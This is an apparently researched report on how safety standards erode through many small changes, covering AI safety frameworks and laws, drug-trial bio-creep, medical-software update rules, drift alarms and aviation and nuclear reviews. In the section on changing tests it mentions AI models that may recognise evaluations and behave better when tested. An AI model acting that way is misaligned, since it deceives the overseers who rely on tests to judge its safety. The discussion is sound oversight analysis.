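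Erosion could also be slow. Suppose each of ten companies ignores any increase of up to 5% in the industry's total risk, measured from the level at the time. After each has used this allowance once, the total has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

After three rounds it is more than four times the original, although every company has stayed within its limit. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

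Small changes can also accumulate across companies, and a ratchet within one company wouldn't solve that problem. A shared limit measured from a fixed date would, but someone would have to divide the allowance among the companies, and nobody has the authority to do that. Without a division, if an industry of ten companies could add no more than 5% to its 2023 level of risk, the first company to use the whole allowance would leave nothing for the other nine.

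### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks, but neither state has imposed a ratchet. Under California's SB 53, codified in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

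| Rules | Duty when a company changes its framework | Limit on loosening |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same | None in the amendment duty |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days | The framework must remain at least state of the art |

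The 30 days in California start when the company makes the change, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons weeks later. The law also sets no standard for what counts as a good reason. This fits the purpose stated in *California SB 53* (2025), "to create more transparency". To address opposition to the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

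SB 53 does make it harder to ignore a promise, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* puts the possible fine at $1 million per violation. But a company that expects to break a clause can amend it first, so a promise has legal force only while it remains in the document. The duty to comply may also discourage companies from writing strong clauses, as Karnofsky fears, though $1 million is a small sum for companies with annual revenues above $500 million.

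New York's duties closely follow California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office might require more of companies that loosen their frameworks, but the requirement to publish a justification is the same for loosening and tightening.

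The European Code comes closest to setting a limit, because a framework that fell well behind the state of the art would no longer comply. It is still not a ratchet on a company's own promises, since a company ahead of the field could loosen its framework considerably and remain compliant, provided it explained the change. The status of competitor clauses is less certain. Williams and colleagues read the Code as apparently allowing companies to compare their security with that of openly available models, but find it less clear whether the same applies to other safeguards.

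The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, provided for licensed outside organisations to assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. The bill is not law, and its sponsor has since revised it. Such an assessment could make a framework harder to loosen if the assessors examined what each amendment to it removed as well as the finished text.

Courts might also penalise a company for loosening a commitment when no statute forbids it. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a danger, adds a safeguard and later weakens it will struggle to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Pointing to a careless rival might not help the company either. They compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines. Some courts would hold every employer liable, even though precautions at any one mine would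 not have prevented the disease.

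## Approval rules compared in a simulation of medical software

Drug companies often test a new treatment against an existing one instead of a placebo. In a *non-inferiority trial*, the company tries to show that the new drug is no worse than the old one, or worse by less than a margin chosen in advance. The new drug doesn't have to work better, since doctors may prefer it if it is cheaper or easier to take.

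Suppose the existing drug cures 60% of patients and the margin is 10 points. The new drug passes only if the trial makes a cure rate of 50% or lower implausible. A measured rate of 57% passes if the uncertainty is 4 points either way, because the lowest plausible rate is then 53%. It fails if the uncertainty is 8 points, because 49% is then plausible.

The new drug may become the comparison drug in the next trial. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how effectiveness can decline as this cycle repeats, a problem known as *bio-creep*. The statistician Thomas Fleming had discussed it in a 2008 article. For example, a second drug that cures 51% of patients could pass against the first, a third that cures 42% could pass against the second, and a fourth could pass while doing worse than a placebo that cures 40%.

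*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not protect the average effect from degrading. According to the study, regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's effect. But if each trial compares a new drug with the latest one, a benefit of 20 points over placebo can still shrink to 10, then 5, then 2.5. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin partly on the comparison drug's own placebo trials.

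Poorly run trials make bio-creep more likely. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups' results look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that this much switching can raise the chance of accepting an inferior drug from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. In a trial meant to prove that a drug is better, the same switching would make that harder to prove.

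### When is an update acceptable?

Manufacturers can update software much faster than they can replace a drug. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI describe future updates in advance, along with a procedure for checking them. Once the agency had approved both, the manufacturer could release updates without seeking approval again. The proposal did not specify the procedure. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed several procedures and simulated which updates each would approve.

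One example is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its *sensitivity*, the share of blockages it detects, was 87%. Its *specificity*, the share of scans without a blockage that it does not flag, was 89%. An update can easily raise one and lower the other, since software that flags more scans tends to find more blockages but raise more false alarms.

Feng and colleagues therefore call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a margin ε worse on any (5 percentage points in their simulations). As with other rules that allow a margin, each update can be acceptable compared with the one before it while the last is unacceptable compared with the original. In the following invented series, each update loses 4 points on one measure and gains 1 on the other.

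| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | | |
| 1 | 76% | 81% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 77% | 77% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 3 | 73% | 78% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4 | 74% | 74% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

A manufacturer could propose such a series in good faith, for example to make the software cheaper or easier to interpret. It could also have worse motives. Feng and colleagues note that companies have used trivial changes to extend patents and to make it harder for competitors to compare products.

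### Four approval rules

| Rule | An update must be acceptable compared with | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The latest approved version | 5% chance of error in each test |
| Baseline | The original version | 5% chance of error in each test |
| BAC | Every approved version | An average of 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds |
| BABR | Every approved version | As for BAC, but more after a proven improvement |

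Reset is a form of step review, and Baseline is a form of baseline anchoring. BAC, short for "bad approval count", treats an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved before it. In the series above, BAC should reject version 2, which is worse than the original on both measures.

Under BAC, a new version can be at most 5 points below the best approved version on each measure. The floor therefore rises as the software improves, without anyone having to choose a new baseline. The rule also requires testing the old and new versions on the same newly collected patient data, so a lucky score in an old test doesn't raise the floor. However, the manufacturer has to keep every approved version in working order.

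### How the error allowance is spent and regained

Because test results vary by chance, each of these rules will sometimes approve a bad update. BAC gives the update proposed in round t a maximum chance of error, α_t, and keeps the total within a limit:

expected bad approvals in the window ≤ sum of α_t in the window ≤ 0.2.

BAC can compare one update with many versions without a separate error allowance for each comparison, because it makes the comparisons in order, oldest version first, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is at most α_t, however many comparisons follow.

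Each proposal uses up part of the 0.2, and the manufacturer gets that part back when the test drops out of the 15-round window. If 15 proposals share the 0.2 equally, each gets about 0.013, roughly a quarter of what Reset allows. A proposal can wait several rounds while more patient data arrives. The rule spreads α_t over repeated looks at the data, so waiting doesn't increase the chance of error.

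With an infinite window, the manufacturer would never get any allowance back. Two hundred proposals would get 0.001 each, and proving the same improvement at that level typically takes about 2.5 times as much data as at 0.05. As more proposals follow, the share for each new one shrinks towards zero and almost nothing passes. Statisticians call this *alpha-death*. The same problem arises for the error budget in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which covers every change a self-modifying AI system ever makes.

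Because the window is finite, the budget for bad approvals renews. Over 200 rounds, 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds adds up to between two and three. This is safer than a safety budget that renews every year, because only the allowance for mistakes renews, not the 5-point margin. Every approved version remains a point of comparison, so even after a mistake, the next update must be acceptable compared with the better versions that came before it.

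BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", lets a manufacturer earn a larger allowance by proving real improvement. One approved version serves as the *benchmark*. To replace it, a later version must be at least as good on both measures and better on one, with no margin. The allowance is then

0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks in the window),

so one new benchmark doubles it to 0.4. In exchange, the guarantee limits bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks instead of limiting their number outright. The benchmark tests have their own error allowance, because a false benchmark would earn credit that the manufacturer didn't deserve.

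Rewarding every approval would be easy to exploit. Suppose one version scores 80% on sensitivity and 78% on specificity, and another scores the reverse. Neither can replace the other as the benchmark, but each is acceptable compared with the other, so a manufacturer could alternate between them and collect a reward every time.

### Each single reference point fails once

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times and averaged the results. They designed the first two simulations to make the rules fail. In the first, the proposals slowly get worse over 200 rounds, each losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other. In the second, which lasts 100 rounds, the proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternately decline and improve for ten rounds at a time.

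| Rule | Final sensitivity after slow deterioration | Final sensitivity after improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 points and specificity by 6.8, both more than the 5-point margin meant to limit the loss. BAC and Baseline each approved about one update and lost about a point.

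Baseline did worst of the four rules in the second simulation. The original version was so poor that even declining updates were usually better, and Baseline approved about 42 of them. The simulation ended partway through a decline, which exaggerates the damage. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 76.6% under Baseline, 79.1% under Reset and 78.7% under BAC.

Reset's good result probably depended on the requirement to improve on at least one measure. The two measures seem to have risen and fallen together in this simulation, so an update that was worse on one was worse on both and failed. A step rule with only a margin could have approved a series of small declines.

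BAC did not beat Baseline in the first simulation or Reset in the second, but it finished within 0.2 points of the better rule both times. A regulator choosing a rule in advance doesn't know whether a company's updates will slowly get worse or alternate between better and worse, so a rule that does well in both cases is more useful than one that is slightly better in one and much worse in the other.

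### The price of caution

In the next two simulations, most proposals were good. In one, the manufacturer kept retraining the same model on more patient data for 40 rounds. In the other, which lasted 20 rounds, each proposal was 4% better than the current version on both measures.

| Rule | Average sensitivity with steady retraining | Average sensitivity with large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 57.4% | 68.2% |
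| Approve everything | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 82.5% | 75.7% |

Approving every update works best when nearly all of them are good, because BAC's stricter tests delay good updates. When the improvements were large, BAC's average sensitivity was 1.8 percentage points lower than Reset's, which would mean 18 more missed cases for every 1,000 patients with the disease. BABR narrowed that gap by less than half a percentage point, and it did not help under steady retraining, where the software rarely improved fast enough to set new benchmarks.

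On average, this loss is almost as large as BAC's benefit in the slow deterioration, where its average sensitivity was 2.3 points above Reset's. Feng and colleagues consider the loss modest, but if good and bad series of updates were equally common, the averages alone would favour BAC only slightly.

The better argument for BAC is that its delays are temporary, while bio-creep under Reset can continue. By the end of the large-improvement simulation, BAC had reached 80.1% and Reset 80.2%. In the slow-deterioration simulation, the gap had grown to 6.3 points, and nothing in Reset would have stopped it from growing further. However, the paper is inconsistent about how fully the cautious rules catch up. Its text gives a 4% difference between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

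### When the better version keeps changing

BAC's guarantee depends on conditions staying roughly constant. Feng and colleagues tested this by making performance rise and fall in waves. When the proposed version was always worse than the current one, BAC approved a bad update in only about one run in 50.

They then shifted the waves so that the proposed version was worse on average but better at certain times. BAC often approved it at one of those times, and the original later became the better version. Sensitivity ended at 63.3% with BAC, compared with 77.3% when the software was never updated. The simulation stops at a time that favours the original, so the averages are closer, at 68.7% and 71.2%, but BAC's is still lower.

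Even defining a mistake is hard in these conditions, because an update that looks bad one month may look very good the next. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either BAC or BABR. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error control holds only if all the data come from one unchanging distribution, and looks for ways to approve good updates when they don't.

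Applying the rules also requires knowing whether the software's answers were right. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for cancer whose makers check it against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A company that updated such a test monthly could release dozens of versions before it knew how well the first had worked. The test can also influence the diagnoses used to judge it, since a positive result may lead doctors to look harder for cancer.

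Even in stable conditions, BAC and BABR can't keep errors low indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and use an automatic rule for the updates in between, but they did not simulate this combination.

### What the FDA's guidance covers

The FDA's 2019 proposal became law in December 2022, when the agency gained explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan lists the updates a manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Updates that follow an approved plan don't need a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises clients that a plan can greatly shorten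 the time to release improved AI models if they follow it exactly.

The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance recommends comparing each updated device with both the original and the last modified version, a combination of the Baseline and Reset rules. With suitable limits, this would have stopped the slow deterioration in the first simulation. The guidance also recommends testing planned changes both separately and together. In one of its examples, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care monitor to reduce false alarms, and the monitor's sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

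Comparing only with the first and latest versions does not protect improvements made in between, as in the example of the chatbot that improved from 60 to 90. With a 5-point margin in each comparison, a device whose sensitivity had risen from 70% to 80% could fall to 68% in three steps of 4 points. BAC would reject the second step because it would leave the device 8 points below the best approved version.

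An appendix to the guidance could close this gap, though it is only a list of questions to consider. One is how the manufacturer will show equal or better performance compared with "previously validated versions, including the original version". A manufacturer that took this to mean *every* earlier version would follow much the same rule as BAC, but the main text mentions only two versions.

The guidance also asks the manufacturer to describe the cumulative impact of all its planned changes and how each affects the others. This could reveal a bad combination before anyone builds it. The description is less useful for repeated changes, because "retrain the model on new data" can be a single item in the plan and happen every month for years. The manufacturer has to state how often it expects to update, but the guidance doesn't recommend a limit on the number of updates.

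The guidance also doesn't recommend a budget for errors across the whole series. It does include the question of how manufacturers will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly, which matters because developers can gradually learn which changes score well on a particular test. But even with fresh data for every test, small error rates would add up over many updates.

When a manufacturer applies for a change outside its plan, it should summarise the updates it has already made. The FDA wants to know how the device performs now, but it doesn't intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate. The guidance sets no date for the kind of expert review that Feng and colleagues suggest, so a manufacturer whose updates all stay within the plan may never have a reason to apply again.

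The law limits one kind of chain. A competitor that claims its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, before any updates under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only once the FDA clears it in a later application. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA authorisation too. For these, the agency recommends submitting a copy marked up against the currently authorised plan. Like a redline of a safety framework, this copy shows only the latest step.

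Other regulators are adopting similar plans. The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator agreed on five principles for them, listed on the page for MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. One is that risk management should keep both individual and cumulative changes appropriate, according to MD+DI's *5 Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans in MLMDs*. In August 2026 the IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, published its final *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

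These methods are harder to apply to generative AI because it produces text or images instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis, so it has no obvious sensitivity or specificity. The FDA (2026) asked in August for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance by the end of September 2027. For a chatbot, developers could instead measure the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. The acceptability test would then reject an update that made the chatbot worse on both.

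## Detecting slow drift and deciding when to review everything again

Feng and colleagues suggest an expert review every couple of years. Small losses can build up unnoticed between reviews, so a company also needs an alarm that responds to a run of them, even when no single loss is large enough to cause concern. Factories have had such an alarm since 1954, when the statistician E. S. Page introduced the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM.

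### A running total of losses

The chart is a running total. After each update, the reviewers add the loss in the score and subtract a small allowance for ordinary variation. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. If x_t is the loss from update t, k the allowance and h the alarm height, then

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when C_t ≥ h.

Suppose each update lowers the chatbot's score by 0.5 points, the allowance is 0.25 and the alarm height is 2. The total rises by 0.25 each time and reaches 2 at the eighth update, when the score has fallen by 4 points. An alarm that sounds only when a single update lowers the score by at least 1 point would never sound.

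Setting negative totals to zero stops old improvements from hiding new losses. If ten updates had each gained 0.5 points before the decline began, the total would have fallen to −7.5 without this rule, and the alarm would have sounded at the 38th losing update instead of the eighth.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that accumulating evidence across samples can reveal a small, persistent shift much faster than judging each sample alone. A chart that accumulates evidence this way works best for one size of shift, which the user chooses in advance. The usual allowance is half the drift reviewers most want to catch, so 0.25 for a drift of 0.5.

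### False alarms and delay

Test scores also vary by chance, so the chart will sometimes signal an alarm when nothing is wrong. Raising the alarm height makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The figures in the table come from a standard approximation, assuming an independent random error of about 1 point in each measured loss.

| Alarm height | Average updates between false alarms | Average updates to detect a drift of 0.5 | Points lost by then |
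|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 77 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 740 | 29 | 14 |

The reviewers' old rule, which rejects any update that appears to lose more than 3 points, gives about as few false alarms as a chart with a height of 8. But it would take 161 updates on average to react to the same drift, by which time the chatbot would have lost 80 points.

With monthly updates, a height of 2 means a false alarm about every year and a half. That seems acceptable in exchange for catching the drift after 3 points, provided that staff still investigate properly after a few false alarms. Halving the tests' random error, which takes about four times as many test requests, would lengthen the gap between false alarms from 18 updates to about 340, while the average delay in catching drift would grow only from six updates to eight.

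However, the chart misses losses that stay within the allowance at each update. Ignoring random error, a drift of 0.2 points per update would keep the total at zero forever, though 100 updates would add up to a loss of 20 points. A developer could also split a 2-point loss into eight updates of 0.25 points each without ever raising the total.

Reviewers can close this gap by charting the total loss since the original version instead of the loss from the latest update. The drift of 0.2 would then set off the alarm at the sixth update. But this chart depends on an accurate first measurement. If a lucky test scored the original chatbot at 90 when its true score was 89.5, an unchanged chatbot would seem half a point worse at every test, and the alarm would sound at the eighth.

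### Records for a later audit

When an alarm sounds, someone has to find out what changed. This requires three kinds of records, which a company has to start keeping before it knows whether it will need them.

| Record | What it should include | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original system in runnable form | The model's weights, its standing instructions, filters and software settings | Give the original a new test |
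| The original tests | The requests, the scoring rules, and the model or instructions used to judge answers | Repeat the first measurement |
| A log of changes | Each change, its date, reason and measured effect, who approved it, and what the reviewers rejected | Tell whether the reason for a change still holds |

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg point out that testers can trace the source of a harmful answer if the base model has been kept. If the base model gives the same answer under the same conditions, the fault was there from the start. If it doesn't, a later change probably caused it. They recommend testing the base and modified models together, and propose a database of models and their modifications.

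Keeping the intermediate versions helps auditors find the change that caused a drop in score. With 64 updates, an auditor can find one bad change in six tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. If the score instead falls a little in every stretch, the loss has accumulated across many changes.

A company that uses another firm's model over the internet may not be able to keep the original version, because the supplier can withdraw it. The company should at least save that version's answers to a large set of requests. Later reviewers can score those answers by new rules, although they can't test the original version on new requests.

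Outsiders should save old versions of written policies too, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to keep only the current version on its website.

### When the test changes

Even a well-maintained test becomes less useful over time. A benchmark *saturates* when nearly every version scores close to full marks, so the scores no longer distinguish between versions. The chatbot might refuse every crude request in a three-year-old test but comply when users try newer tricks.

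The company then needs a harder test, and a way to connect the new scores to the old ones. It can get this by running both tests on the same versions:

| Version | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 |
| After five updates | 75 | 50 |
| After ten updates | 60 | 30 |

Here 15 points on the old test correspond to 20 on the new one, so a floor of 85 becomes about 63. Two versions are enough to draw this line, so the company can use the third to check it. If the latest version had scored 45 on the new test, no single conversion would have fit all three, probably because the two tests measure partly different things. The company would then have had to set a new floor by looking at what the original did on the new test.

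If the company changes tests repeatedly, it should run the newest test on the original version each time instead of converting scores through all the tests in between. If five conversions each overstate the latest version's score by 2 points, together they would hide a 10-point loss.

Conversion fails altogether if a model behaves better because it recognises that someone is testing it. Anthropic's current policy says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Suppose reviewers reword the harmful requests from the old test to look like ordinary messages. The original model refuses 90% of the old requests and 88% of the reworded ones, so the rewording makes little difference to it. The latest version refuses 89% of the old requests and 65% of the reworded ones, a drop from the original of 1 point on the old test and 23 points on the new one.

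The latest version might have recognised the original test, which would explain this, or it might be worse at spotting harm in casual language. Either way, the lower figure is the one that applies to ordinary users, so the company should use the reworded test for both versions. A more capable model may eventually recognise that test too.

### Anthropic's triggers

An alarm is one reason for a full review. Others are a large enough accumulation of change and the passage of time, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used both. It required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, which meant either of two things:

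- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted in months because it had no good way to measure the effect of these improvements.

The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

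Because the count started from the last comprehensive assessment, small steps accumulated. Three successive improvements, each equivalent to 1.6 times the compute, multiply to about 4.1, so the third would trigger an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, none would have triggered one. Restarting the count after each assessment did little harm, since Anthropic assessed the model against fixed capability thresholds.

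But it tested for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic ran it on models without their safety training so that refusals would not hide those abilities. It would therefore have missed a decline like the chatbot's. A separate rule required the company to re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with a schedule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Williams and Freund describe. Under version 3.4, it must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The company decides what counts as significant, and the policy sets no numerical threshold like the fourfold increase.

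The reference point for these extra analyses can also move with each release, because an analysis in the document accompanying a new model counts as a new reference point. A series of modest improvements, each with its own analysis, might therefore never trigger an extra one. The regular reports should show the accumulated change, since they cover the absolute level of risk. They also list changes in safeguards, but only those made since the previous report.

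### Europe's one-third rule

Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on legal duties as its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

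The guidelines don't specify whether to count successive modifications together. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model three times, using 15% of the original compute each time. No single modification exceeds the threshold, but the total of 45% does. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes this gap and advises companies to keep a running count, because other parts of the rules emphasise cumulative compute and a model's whole life cycle.

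When different companies modify a model in turn, it is harder to decide what counts as the original. If each company measured the one-third limit against the version it received, three modifications just under the limit could bring total training to almost 2.4 times the first model's without any of the companies becoming a provider. The Commission could prevent both problems by stating that all modifications since the last version with a responsible provider count together toward the limit.

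Even then, compute would be a poor trigger for reviewing safety. Each round of fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments used 5,000 examples. At a generous 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per example, that is 5 million tokens, while Llama 2's original training used about 2 trillion. One pass through the examples would therefore take about 1/400,000 of the original compute, yet the first round lowered the safety score by 13 points. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present.

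Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a check for new or greater risks. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the modified model's behaviour with the original's, either across its range of abilities or answer by answer. This is another use of baseline anchoring, and it would catch changes that use little compute but have large effects. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

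EU law has a clearer reference point for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must assess the system before sale and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, observes that general-purpose systems lack such an assessed baseline. It also points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider can therefore reduce the number of changes that require a new assessment by foreseeing more of them in the first.

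CERRE gives an example in which reviewing one product at a time is not enough. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarms on the ward. An update that the provider had planned for makes the first system more accurate. But it also slightly changes what the score means, so the ward alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. A full review would have to cover all the connected systems.

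### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Regulators of older technologies have had to decide how long a design can keep changing under its original approval. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer can get a new version approved by amending an existing certificate instead of applying for a new certificate. In 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule that expanded the conditions under which a changed aircraft must meet the latest safety standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was necessary because incremental changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original products.

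In its guidance on the rule, the FAA (2003) told applicants to consider the cumulative effect of earlier design changes, counted from the last time the latest regulations were applied. The count therefore restarts only when the aircraft meets current standards, not whenever the manufacturer gets another change approved.

The Boeing 737 shows how much an aircraft can change under one certificate. The FAA first certified it in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX, its fourth generation, as an amendment to that certificate in 2017. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

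The 737 MAX crashes were partly the result of a single bad change, because the plane's software introduced a new hazard that reviewers didn't fully understand. But the 50 years of small changes before it also mattered. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, and the FAA let it keep an older style of crew-warning system after the company argued that a modern one would be impractical.

The FAA's 2013 notice says that applicants must evaluate a change and its effect on the product, not recertify the whole aircraft. After the crashes, an international panel of regulators recommended judging every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. Reform has been slow. In April 2024, the FAA set up a committee to consider new rules for changed products, which produced the *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

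Nuclear regulators in many countries have plants reviewed at regular intervals, even when no one has proposed a change. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a full safety review of each plant about every ten years, and EU law requires one at least that often. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards and examine the combined effects of ageing and past modifications. The American limits on added reactor risk, by contrast, apply when an owner proposes a change.

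Ten years would be far too long for a chatbot with monthly updates, which would change 120 times between reviews. A company can choose the interval by working out how much loss could build up without triggering its alarm. With an allowance of 0.25 points per update, the chatbot could lose up to 3 points a year without triggering it. If the company can accept an undetected loss of 6 points, it needs a full review at least every two years.

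### Who may reset the baseline

A full review often ends with a new baseline, and the rules above give that decision to different people.

| Rule | Starting point for the next comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The last model with a comprehensive assessment | The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy |
| American aviation | The last time the product met the latest standards | The FAA |
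| Ten-yearly nuclear reviews | Current safety standards | The national regulator |

In aviation and nuclear power, an outside regulator can refuse a reset of the baseline. An AI company without one should at least bar anyone who approved the updates from approving the new baseline, since a reset makes their past decisions look correct. Raising the baseline after a confirmed improvement is less risky, so the ordinary reviewers can do it. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy and to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about them. This separates the people who propose a change from those who approve it, but the requirement to consult the trust doesn't give it a veto.

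Whoever decides should see the original and current systems tested side by side on the same up-to-date tests, along with the log of changes.

The evidence should also show how much of an apparent loss comes from a faulty test and how much is real. Suppose the company removes the nurses' wrongly labelled questions from its test, then scores the original chatbot at 88 and the current one at 70. The correction reduces the apparent loss from 30 points to 18, but someone still has to decide whether those 18 points are acceptable. If the company simply made the current chatbot the new baseline because the old test was wrong, later comparisons would no longer count the 18-point loss.

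To keep resets from erasing past drift, the company can limit the total loss across all of them. If B_j is the baseline after the j-th reset and L is the lifetime limit, every new baseline must satisfy

B_j ≥ S_0 − L.

If the original score is 90 and the limit is 15 points, the baseline can never go below 75. The company could reset it to 84 after the first review and 79 after the second, but not to 74 after the third. When the company changes tests, it should rescore the original and apply the limit on the new scale.

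Every review should report the loss since the latest baseline and the loss since the first one. The third review would report the proposed fall from 79 to 74 as a loss of 5 points since the latest baseline and 16 since the first. If the company still wanted the lower score, its board would have to raise the lifetime limit and publish the reason.
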